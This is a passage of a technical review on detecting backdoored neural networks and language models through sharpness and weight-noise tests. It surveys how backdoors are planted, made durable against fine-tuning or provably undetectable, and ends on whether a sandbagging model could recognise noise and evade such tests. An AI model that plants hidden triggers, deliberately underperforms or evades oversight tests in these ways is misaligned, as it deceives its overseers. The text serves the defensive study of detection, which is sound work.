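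### One network, two loss surfaces

In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured sharpness separately on clean and triggered inputs. They trained a variant of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several attacks, poisoning 10% of the training images each time, and estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues and trace from 1,024 images.

On clean images, most of the networks were at relatively flat points on the loss surface. On triggered images, the surface was even flatter for three attacks that make the same change to every image (LF, SIG and TrojanNN), but it could be very sharp for three that compute a different change for each image (Input-Aware, SSBA and WaNet).

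The loss function suggests why a fixed trigger can give a flat surface. Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives the labelled class a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is that class's lead in score. The loss is $-\log p$, and its curvature along a single weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w^2} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}\right)^2 - (1-p)\,\frac{\partial^2 z}{\partial w^2}.$$

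Both terms shrink as the network becomes more certain. When $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.09 to 0.001 and the factor $1-p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.001. A network that has learned to assign one class to any input containing a particular pattern is likely to be very certain when the pattern is present.

BadNets, the classic attack with a small fixed patch, is an exception, because its loss surface on triggered images is very sharp. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch strongly activates one path through the network. In the formula, this would mean a large $\partial z/\partial w$, which can outweigh the small factor in front of it.

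WaNet was unusual because its network was very sharp on clean images too, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.2. An examiner without the trigger might notice such a network. But the published plots include no untampered network for comparison, and WaNet's attacker also controls the training procedure, which can change sharpness by itself. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* found backdoored classifiers sharper than clean ones, so the evidence on ordinary images is mixed.

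Sharpness and noise tests on triggered images require the trigger. An examiner who has it can get a quicker and more conclusive result by counting how many triggered images the network assigns to the attacker's class.

Repairing a backdoored network can also make its loss surface sharper. Wu and colleagues applied four defences to networks backdoored with BadNets and with another fixed-trigger attack. The surfaces generally became sharper, especially after the defence that makes the network unlearn suspicious training images and the one that removes sensitive neurons. An examiner who rejected sharp networks might therefore accept a backdoored network and reject the repaired version. Sharpness measured on triggered images is not very informative after a repair, because the network is no longer at a minimum for that data.

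### Backdoors written directly into the weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training on poisoned images. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained classifiers. They looked for neurons they could disable without reducing accuracy, and chose those that responded most differently to images with and without the trigger. They increased the weights leading into these neurons until the responses to clean and triggered images barely overlapped, then connected the neurons to the class they wanted the network to choose. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by no more than about 3%.

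To protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, the attacker can also adjust each chosen neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that the neuron's output stays near zero on clean images. This should also help hide the backdoor from a sharpness measurement. If a neuron's output is exactly zero on every clean image, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on the clean loss, and their entries in the Hessian are zero, even though the same weights strongly affect the network's output on triggered images. In practice, some clean images still activate these neurons, so the enlarged weights could add some curvature to the clean loss.

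Hong, Carlini and Kurakin also considered weight noise, but as a way to remove the backdoor. They expected that noise or fine-tuning would erase a backdoor made of very small edits, and that inspecting the distribution of weights would expose one made of very large edits. They therefore made their edits large enough to survive noise but kept the new weights within each layer's existing range. An examiner has little reason to expect random noise to disrupt such a backdoor more than it disrupts ordinary performance.

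### Random noise on images and a directed search

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) studies input-triggered backdoors and lists "Gaussian noise analysis" among its methods, but the noise is added to the images, so it does not directly test weight noise. A red team trained pairs of small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, and a blue team had to pick the backdoored network from each pair. One network was clean, and the other was trained on a dataset in which 20% of the images had a small red triangle in the corner and the label "truck". The triangle worked on about 90% of test images, and the two networks' accuracy on ordinary images differed by only 0.4% on average.

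For the noise test, the blue team added more and more Gaussian noise to ordinary test images and recorded how well each network still recognised each class. They compared each network's results with those of a clean network they had trained themselves, and picked the one that differed more as the backdoored one. The table compares this test with the other methods they tried, and guessing would be right half the time.

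| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on images, all classes | 58% |
| Gaussian noise on images, trucks only | 54% |
| Learned changes to internal signals (MELBO) | 43% |
| Comparison of internal features (crosscoders) | 9 of 15 |
| Which pixels influence the answer (integrated gradients) | 11 of 15 |
| Directed changes to images (FGSM), all classes | 82% |
| Directed changes to images (FGSM), trucks only | 100% |

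If the noise test used 50 pairs, as the MELBO and FGSM tests did, a result of 58% or better would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Even 11 out of 15 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Focusing on trucks should have helped the noise test, since the backdoor affected that class most, but the test's accuracy fell.

FGSM uses the network's gradient to change an image in the direction that most favours a chosen class. The blue team measured how easily such changes could switch each network's classifications from one class to another, and guessed that the network that switched more easily had the backdoor. As with changes to weights, a gradient can find a useful direction that random noise mostly misses.

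FGSM's perfect score depended on a hint that identified the truck class, and the altered images did not reveal the red triangle. The blue team also knew that exactly one network in each pair was faulty, whereas someone examining a single downloaded network does not know whether it is faulty. In another round, FGSM correctly picked out a network that had no backdoor but lacked the other network's training against adversarial images, so a high vulnerability score is not specific to backdoors.

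### A search for the weight change that imitates a trigger

A directed search can also work on the weights. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for language models that classify text, for example as positive or negative reviews. It targets triggers with no fixed wording, such as a poetic style, a particular sentence structure, or the unusual predictability of text written by another language model. For example, an attacker can turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger word have no fixed word to find in such cases.

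CLIBE is based on the idea that a backdoored model already contains neurons that can overrule its normal judgement. A suitable weight change should switch them on without the trigger, and should then affect nearly every text. The examiner needs the weights and a general collection of text, but no triggered examples. The method has these steps:

1. Choose a source label and a target label, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and collect ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently gives the source label.
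2. Take up to 80 of these texts and search for a small change to the weights of one attention layer that makes the model give them the target label. The search also rewards similar internal representations of the texts.
3. Apply the changed model to the remaining texts and record how far the target label's score leads, or trails, the best of the others.
4. Repeat for every pair of labels, and flag the model if the leads are tightly clustered for any pair.

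The size of the weight change has to be limited because a large enough change can make any model give every text the same label. The search can also overfit by finding a change that works only on its 80 texts. To make overfitting harder, Zeng and colleagues let the changed layer affect only ten tokens in each text and fill the other positions with internal signals from a different text.

CLIBE measures the clustering with entropy. It divides the possible leads into intervals of width 0.5 and computes

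$$-\sum_i q_i \log q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of leads in interval $i$. If all the leads fall in one interval, the entropy is zero, and if they are spread evenly over 20 intervals, it is 3.0. The threshold is 2.0, roughly the entropy of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one example, a backdoored model scored 1.11 and a clean one 2.89. Zeng and colleagues chose entropy over the average lead because an attacker could train a backdoor to give its target label with only moderate confidence, which would lower the average but leave the leads clustered.

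### How well does CLIBE work?

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 960 clean and 1,080 backdoored models, built from BERT and the related model RoBERTa. The table gives the share of backdoored models that CLIBE flagged. The first two columns of results show the range across four datasets. The last column covers triggers that work only on texts from one category, and its results come from a single dataset of news articles.

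| Trigger | BERT, any category | RoBERTa, any category | BERT, one category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable machine-written text | 90–100% | 90–100% | 75% |
| Writing style | 95–100% | 85–100% | 96% |
| Sentence structure | 75–100% | 80–100% | 58% |
| False alarms on clean models | 0–7.5% | 0–10% | 7.5% |

For triggers that work on any category, CLIBE's F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, averaged above 0.90. It beat or equalled four competing methods in 23 of the 24 combinations of trigger, dataset and model, even though Zeng and colleagues set the competitors' thresholds to maximise their F1 scores. The weakest result was for sentence-structure triggers limited to one category. There, a method that reconstructs trigger words found 54% of the backdoored models, almost as many as CLIBE.

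Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged one as probably backdoored. The average false-alarm rate in their experiments was about 3%, so one or two false alarms would be normal among 49 clean models, and the flag alone is weak evidence. However, they sent Hugging Face details of the model's backdoor behaviour.

The method suits classifiers with few labels. Four labels already require 12 searches, although CLIBE saves time by abandoning the least promising pairs of labels early. A chatbot has no such list of labels, but Zeng and colleagues extended the method to text-generating models, the largest with at least 1.3 billion weights. This version only detects models altered to produce toxic text, so it also requires knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

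### Why backdoored models look flatter after the change

After finding the weight changes, Zeng and colleagues measured the Hessian of ten backdoored and ten clean models at their changed weights. The sum of the squared eigenvalues was much smaller in the backdoored models. This is compatible with backdoored models being more sensitive to weight changes, because the two claims concern different places on the loss surface. Weight changes easily push a backdoored model towards the target label, and the loss surface is flat where it ends up.

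A simplified example shows why a small change to a backdoored model's weights can push untriggered inputs into the target class. Suppose a model scores an input with two features as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives the target label when the score is positive. Ordinary inputs from the other class are at $(-1, 0)$, and a faint trigger moves them to $(-1, 0.1)$. A clean model with weights $(1, 0)$ scores both at −1. A backdoored model with the same first weight needs a second weight of 20 for the trigger to raise the score from −1 to 1. Changing its first weight from 1 to −1 then gives untriggered inputs a score of 1 as well. That change is about 10% of the length of the backdoored model's weight vector, whereas a 10% change to the clean model's weights can raise the score of untriggered inputs only to −0.9.

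Zeng and colleagues proved a more general version for a small two-layer network. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the data and assumes that the trigger is faint compared with the difference between classes. With high probability, some small weight change makes the backdoored network assign the target label to ordinary inputs, while no equally small change does this in the clean network. The size of a change is measured relative to the size of the weights, as in the magnitude-aware measures of sharpness. The proof does not cover BERT, for which the evidence is experimental.

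The loss is probably flat after the push because the backdoor is strong. The attacker trained certain neurons to override the rest of the model, so once they are active, the model predicts the target label by a wide margin on almost every text. High certainty tends to mean low curvature, as the earlier formula shows. A clean model has no such neurons, so the search has to force the chosen texts across a boundary without them, and the result is more likely to depend on fine details of the weights. An examiner who measured sharpness only at the released weights would miss this difference.

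Random noise might occasionally find these regions too. Zeng and colleagues plotted the target label's probability as they moved the weights of a backdoored model and a clean one along two random directions. The backdoored model's plot had three peaks of high confidence, and the clean model's had none. This is suggestive, but it comes from only a few models, and the researchers knew which label to plot. If a model with added noise gave every input the same label, an examiner would also have to rule out ordinary damage from the noise, which had the same effect on some of the image classifiers described earlier.

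### Sharpness over a sequence of small batches

Tan and colleagues propose directional sharpness, a measure that combines directed weight changes with repeated sampling. They designed it to predict how well a model performs on new data, then tested whether it also detects faulty training. Its steps come from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for flat minima. In each step, SAM finds a nearby point where the loss is higher, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

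The examiner starts from the released weights and usually takes ten such steps, drawing a fresh batch of 16 training examples each time. Before each step, the examiner records the loss $L_t$ on the batch and the sharpness $s_t$, which is the radius of the search multiplied by the length of the batch's gradient. Tan and colleagues use a magnitude-aware version that scales each part of the gradient by the size of its weight. Directional sharpness is then the amount of fluctuation over the run:

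$$\operatorname{std}_t\left[\log\left(\frac{s_t^2}{L_t} + \epsilon\right)\right],$$

where std is the standard deviation over the steps and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the ratio $s_t^2/L_t$ takes the values 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, the result is about 0.05. If it takes the values 2, 0.1, 8, 0.5 and 20, the result is about 1.9. Despite its name, the measure never computes the Hessian. It measures how erratically the gradient behaves from one small batch to the next.

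Small batches can reveal disagreement that an average over the whole dataset hides. Suppose a network has one weight, and half of the training examples have a gradient of +10 and the other half −10. The average gradient is zero, so the sharpness computed on the full dataset is zero as well. For random batches of 16, the gradient typically has a size of $10/\sqrt{16} = 2.5$. Tan and colleagues prove the general formula, in which the difference between the mean squared sharpness on batches of size $B$ and the squared sharpness on the full dataset is approximately

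$$\frac{\rho^2}{B}\,(1-c)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i\|^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the radius, $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $c$ is the coherence, which is 1 when all the gradients agree and 0 when they cancel. The formula holds for any model. To apply it to backdoors, Tan and colleagues assume that faulty training lowers the coherence on clean data. Earlier research on backdoors and memorised examples gives some support for this assumption, but it need not hold for every attack.

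### What the stability bound guarantees

Tan and colleagues also prove that sharpness stays bounded if the model is near a stable minimum. They call a minimum stable if SAM steps starting nearby never raise the expected loss above some constant $C$ times its starting value, $L(w_0)$. Suppose that the curvature never exceeds $\Lambda$ in any direction, and that the variance of a single example's gradient is at most $\sigma_g^2$ times the loss. A batch's squared gradient is on average the full gradient's squared length plus the variance from sampling, so

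$$\mathbb{E}[s_t^2] \le \rho^2\left(2\Lambda + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{B}\right)\mathbb{E}[L(w_t)] \le \rho^2\left(2\Lambda + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{B}\right) C\,L(w_0).$$

The proof also assumes that the released model is close to a perfect fit to its training data, and replaces the network's predictions with a linear approximation around that fit. It makes the standard assumption that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is still high.

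A stable minimum implies bounded sharpness, so sharpness that keeps growing exponentially implies an unstable minimum. But bounded sharpness does not prove stability, and ten steps are too few to establish lasting exponential growth. The theorem also bounds $s_t^2$, whereas the final measure is the fluctuation in the logarithm of a ratio. The theorem therefore motivates the test, but experiments are needed to determine whether the test detects backdoors.

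### Results on backdoors and label noise

Tan and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy, one clean and one faulty, and computed both kinds of sharpness on the clean training data. The table gives the clean model's value divided by the faulty model's. A ratio near 1 means the two models are not separated, and a smaller ratio means they are separated more clearly. Static sharpness is a single magnitude-aware measurement on the full dataset.

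| Fault | Directional sharpness | Static sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets backdoor, VGG-16 | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| BadNets backdoor, ResNet-18 | 0.253 | 0.972 |
| Sharpness-aware poisoning attack, ResNet-18 | 0.016 | 0.217 |
| Backdoor, small language model | 0.053 | 0.630 |
| Memorised random noise, small language model | 0.083 | 0.664 |
| 10% wrong labels | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| 5% wrong labels | 0.079 | 0.546 |
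| 1% wrong labels | 0.122 | 0.676 |

The backdoored VGG-16 scored about 16 times as high as its clean partner, although only 1% of its training images contained the trigger. The backdoored ResNet-18 scored only four times as high as its clean partner, but static sharpness barely distinguished that pair. The sharpness-aware attack, which uses poisoned images designed to keep working if the victim's training varies, produced the largest difference. The language models had only four layers, so these results are weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

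Directional sharpness does not measure how serious a fault is. The network trained on 10% wrong labels was closer in sharpness to its clean partner than the one trained on 1%, perhaps because Tan and colleagues stopped training the 10% pair early, at 90% accuracy on the training data.

In another experiment, they trained two VGG-16 networks on clean data, one with SAM and one with ordinary gradient descent. The directional sharpness was 1.123 for the SAM network and 5.711 for the other, a ratio of 0.197. Sharpness separated these two clean networks more clearly than it separated the clean and backdoored ResNet-18s, so an examiner whose reference model was trained with SAM could easily mistake an ordinary network for a backdoored one. Tan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with several models of known quality trained for the same task.

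### The need for authentic training data

The calculation takes less than half a second for a VGG-16 network, but it requires the training data. Tan and colleagues assume someone has authenticated this data, so the model's provider cannot replace or alter it. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could choose examples on which the model looks stable.

Providers who want to keep their data private could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving the directional sharpness of a VGG-11 network would take 89 minutes, while proving that its whole training run was honest would take over 13 years. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin recommend proving the training run because they doubt that any examination of finished weights can reliably find a handcrafted backdoor. The sharpness proof confirms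 only that the provider calculated the score correctly from the agreed data, so a backdoored model with a low score would still pass.

Authentic data may also contain poisoned images that the developer has not noticed. The experiments above used the clean version of the training set, which such a developer would not have. If 1% of the images were poisoned, about 15% of batches of 16 would include at least one, and Tan and colleagues do not report how this affects the score.

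Some backdoors may be impossible to detect from the model and its training data. The trigger can be a kind of input that the data doesn't represent, and the attacker's aim can be statistically independent of everything in the dataset.

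## Do the signals survive an attacker who knows about the tests?

An attacker can flatten the loss surface around an input-triggered backdoor. Even if nobody measures sharpness, the attacker has a reason to do this, because a flat backdoor is harder to remove by fine-tuning. Behaviour that appears only after a weight change is harder to hide completely, because the model has to behave differently at two nearby settings of its weights. Random noise may still not reveal the difference. For a few restricted kinds of network, there is a proof that no efficient test of the weights can find a certain backdoor.

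### Why durable backdoors are flat

A backdoor in a public language model is of little use to an attacker if it disappears when users train the model further. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* that further training often does remove backdoors. They planted backdoors in three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, so that a trigger in the prompt produced an insult or a refusal. They shifted the weights along two directions and measured the loss on the backdoor's training objective. For ordinary backdoors, this loss was low only in a narrow region with steep sides, and modest fine-tuning on harmless data could move the model out of that region.

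Zhao and colleagues then trained backdoors to have a broad, smooth region of low loss. These backdoors kept a high attack success rate after fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, mathematics and general instructions. The researchers argue that SAM, the flatness-seeking training method described in the previous section, is not ideal here because it treats all weights alike, while a backdoor usually depends on a small, sensitive set of directions. Their own method concentrates on the weights that matter most to the backdoor.

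Pham, Ta and colleagues had already tried a similar idea on image classifiers in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024). They combined a search for flatness with training that simulates a user's later fine-tuning, and also tested each part separately. The table shows the attack success rate for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a small coloured square as the trigger.

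| How the attacker trained the network | No treatment | Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | Learning from a fine-tuned copy | Fine-tuning with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 99.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Flatness only | 100% | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Simulated fine-tuning only | 99.99% | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
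| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flatness alone gave strong protection against only one of the four treatments. It worked much better when combined with simulated fine-tuning, so flatness does not fully explain durability.

The steep sides that Zhao and colleagues found would be hard to see without the trigger. Pham and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from an ordinary backdoored network to its fine-tuned version. The loss on triggered images rose and the attack success rate fell almost to zero, but loss and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. An examiner without the trigger would have seen a nearly flat surface all along that line. Flattening the backdoor therefore removes a signal that such an examiner mostly couldn't detect anyway.

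Making a backdoor durable may also make the network look less suspicious on clean data. When Pham and colleagues began fine-tuning on clean images, the gradients were much larger in the ordinary backdoored networks than in the durable ones. The durable networks would therefore probably score lower on worst-case sharpness within a small radius. But this comparison included only backdoored networks, so it doesn't show how either kind would compare with a clean one.

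An attacker who controls the training might also use SAM to lower a backdoored network's directional sharpness. In the previous section, SAM lowered the directional sharpness of a clean network. However, directional sharpness did expose a sharpness-aware poisoning attack.

Low sharpness is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, and the backdoors that a sharpness test misses may be the most likely to survive users' fine-tuning. A backdoor with a broad region of low loss should also be harder to remove with weight noise.

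### Flatness without retraining

An attacker can also make the gradient vanish by changing a network's structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that every network built from threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, has an equivalent network whose gradient is zero for every loss function. The equivalent network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing one weight can alter at most one copy's output, so the vote stays the same.

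A small change to any single weight then leaves the loss unchanged, so every diagonal entry of the Hessian is zero, and so is the trace, even on triggered inputs. The vote also hides some of the effect of random noise. If noise makes each copy answer a given input wrongly 10% of the time, at least two of the three copies will be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

A careful examiner would detect this trick by noticing the three identical copies in the released network. A worst-case search could also change two copies at once. The theorem still shows that zero curvature is compatible with any behaviour, which strengthens the rescaling objection from the section on sharpness.

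### Behaviour that must appear after a weight change

Suppose a planted behaviour appears in 1% of a released model's answers, and in 91% after fine-tuning moves the weights by 3 units, about as far as general instruction training moved Qwen2.5-7B. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the rate must rise by an average of 30 percentage points per unit. No training method can avoid this, because the attacker needs the rate to rise that much over that distance.

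A sharpness test on ordinary text may still miss this rise, and random noise may miss it too, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' quantization-activated Phi-2.

By contrast, noise made the fine-tuning-activated model built by Gloaguen and colleagues advertise in nearly every answer. The guarantee by Chen and colleagues from the section on noise can help show whether an attacker could avoid this, because it also applies to the rate of a planted behaviour. If the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in 90% of its answers under noise with standard deviation σ, and the released weights are a distance σ from the fine-tuned ones, the same noise must bring out the behaviour in at least 61% of the released model's answers. In that case, the attacker cannot hide the behaviour from a noise test. But if the distance is 3 units, σ would also have to be 3, and Qwen2.5-7B lost all its coding ability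 at σ = 0.006. At σ = 0.003, the distance is 1,000 times σ and the guaranteed rate is practically zero. At noise levels such a model could withstand, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour will appear.

Whether noise exposes the behaviour in practice depends on how the attacker trains the model. Gloaguen and colleagues did not try to keep the behaviour hidden under noise. An attacker who knew about the test could train the model to behave normally both at the released weights and when noise is added to them.

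The geometry allows for a hidden behaviour that fine-tuning activates but Gaussian noise does not. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and the behaviour appears once they have moved 1 unit within 100 directions that fine-tuning often uses. Noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights about 32 units in total but only about 0.01 units within those 100 directions. Fine-tuning that moved them 3 units in total could activate the behaviour if it moved them at least 1 unit within those directions. However, fine-tuning on different users' datasets may not share such a small set of directions, which would make the attack harder. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moves along nearly the worst-case directions for a model's abilities, so some kinds of training do favour particular directions, but this doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning does.

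Experiments on ordinary abilities also suggest that a narrow region is hard to find at random. Gröger and colleagues compared the size of the region in which a behaviour appears with how often random noise produced a model that was better at it. Across 72 model-behaviour pairs, noise produced an improved model for none of the pairs in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% of those in the widest quarter. Region size correlated moderately with the density of improved models, at 0.43. Nobody had hidden these behaviours, so the experiment does not show how narrow an attacker could make a region.

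Dufour and colleagues propose instead that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the model's output scores. If this is also true of planted behaviours, noise would most easily expose those whose words the model is already close to choosing. An attacker might then hide an advertisement by making the brand name extremely unlikely at the released weights, but this is speculation.

### A proof that covers every efficient test

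The main results in the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues concern input-triggered backdoors. The strongest kind, a white-box undetectable backdoor, remains hidden from examiners who can see all the weights and the training data. To define it, they compare the models produced by an honest training algorithm with those produced by a malicious one. Let $T$ be any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and that outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

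$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{honest model})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model})=1]\big|$$

becomes negligible as the problem grows. A test that flags 5% of honest models would then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist for a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random Gaussian numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights $a_i$, and the network classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

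$$\sum_i a_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the list of random weights for hidden unit $i$ and $b_i$ is a random shift.

The malicious trainer follows the same algorithm on the same data but replaces the random weights. The replacements look Gaussian, but for a secret list of numbers $k$, every product $g_i^\top k$ is very close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and so of their sum, and the network gives the opposite answer. $k$ is small compared with the change normally needed to alter a classification.

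The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption, which is well studied but unproven.

### Why sharpness and noise tests cannot escape

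Suppose the Hessian trace could separate honest networks from backdoored ones. Someone could then take a set of random-looking numbers, use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights normally and compute the trace to learn whether the numbers were truly Gaussian. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient method can make that distinction. The same argument applies to any efficient test, including a noise sweep, a polynomial-time worst-case search, a combination of these, or a test not yet invented.

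The argument doesn't cover tests that use the secret $k$, but an examiner who had $k$ could add it to an input and watch the answer change. Even a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help unless it also covered the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random rectifiers. It relies on an assumption about sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

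These results cover a narrow class of networks, whereas most practical networks have many trained layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that they apply to specific training algorithms and not to deep learning in general. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, but it is hidden only from examiners who can query the model without seeing its weights. Their method adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, and someone reading the weights might find this component.

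The theorem also describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't guarantee that a backdoor in a particular small network will evade a particular test. Nor does it rule out removing the backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these white-box backdoors survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes at least as strong as those the first construction provides, so the attacker gains less than the theorem might suggest.

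Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the first construction with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models. The construction is therefore practical to implement, but the evidence that it is undetectable still comes from the proof, because another test might detect the backdoor where these few failed.

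### Extensions to other networks

Several groups have tried to extend these results to more realistic networks, with different limitations.

The 2024 paper on obfuscated networks covers a much broader class of models, including language models. Its method relies on cryptographic obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide its inner workings while keeping it functional. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem therefore does not apply to language models trained in the usual way.

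Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks, which holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses the input from $n$ values to $m$, and the later layers may not magnify or shrink differences too much. Any test then flags honest and backdoored models at rates that differ by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 values to 100, this is about 10 percentage points. The backdoor is unusual in that it lets the attacker change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which could help a harmful input pass as a harmless one.

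In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by making a small change to the final layers and adding Gaussian weight noise to hide it. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. The backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

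An examiner who has the original classifier for comparison may notice the added noise through a fall in accuracy or a change in sharpness, and the theorem does not rule this out. But the same test would also flag a harmless classifier with the noise added, so it would not identify the backdoor.

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) criticise this reference because ordinary training does not produce such noisy models. Their own attack strengthens a direction that a trained classifier already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, without proof, that no practical test can detect the change.

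Eggen and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor with Gaussian weight noise, using as much as they could without lowering clean accuracy by more than 5%. Attack success rates afterwards ranged from 55% to 100%, which they take as evidence of the backdoor's robustness. But some triggered images also fooled the clean classifier, so part of the remaining success did not come from the backdoor. For one pair of blood-cell types, the attack worked on 49% of images in the clean network, 90% in the backdoored one and 55% after noise, so noise removed most of the backdoor's added effect. For another pair, the rates were 19%, 96% and 89%, so most of the effect survived.

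All these theorems and conjectures concern changes to the input. A similar theorem could not show that behaviour is undetectable if it appears openly after a known form of quantization, because rounding the weights and running the model is an efficient test. For example, a program that counted brand names would detect the advertisement, and the existence of such a program rules out the theorem even if no examiner has thought to write it. The behaviour could remain undetectable only if it also required a hidden input trigger or appeared too rarely to measure. A theorem about noise tests alone is still possible, since random noise need not have the same effect as rounding.

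### Could a model recognise the noise?

A sandbagging model might defeat a noise test by noticing the noise and deliberately continuing to underperform. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models could notice the noise. The researchers showed two sentences to eight language models with 8 to 36 billion weights, and added noise to the activations for one of the sentences. When asked which sentence was perturbed, every model was at least around 80% accurate at a suitable noise level, and most reached 100%.

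In a harder test, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether anything had perturbed it. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level at which they could still answer simple questions reliably, most models answered "yes" at least 95.9% of the time. Their answers to unrelated questions showed that the noise was not making them say "yes" to everything. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the ability to locate the noise appeared during pre-training, so it did not depend on later training to follow instructions or be safe.

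These results do not show that a model can evade a weight-noise test. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the signals for only one sentence of the prompt, so the model had undisturbed text to compare it with. Weight noise affects every sentence, including the question, and stays the same throughout the test. The researchers also asked the model about the disturbance directly, and did not test whether a model that noticed it would then hide an ability.

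Even a model that recognises the noise might not be able to evade the test. Tice and colleagues' test relies on noise disrupting whatever causes the underperformance, and the model may be unable to repair that damage. A model trained to imitate a weaker one, as Cedar was in the auditing game, can resist noise without recognising it. To test evasion directly, researchers could prompt a model to sandbag, add noise to its weights, tell it in some runs that examiners use noise to detect sandbagging, and measure whether its score rises less in those runs.
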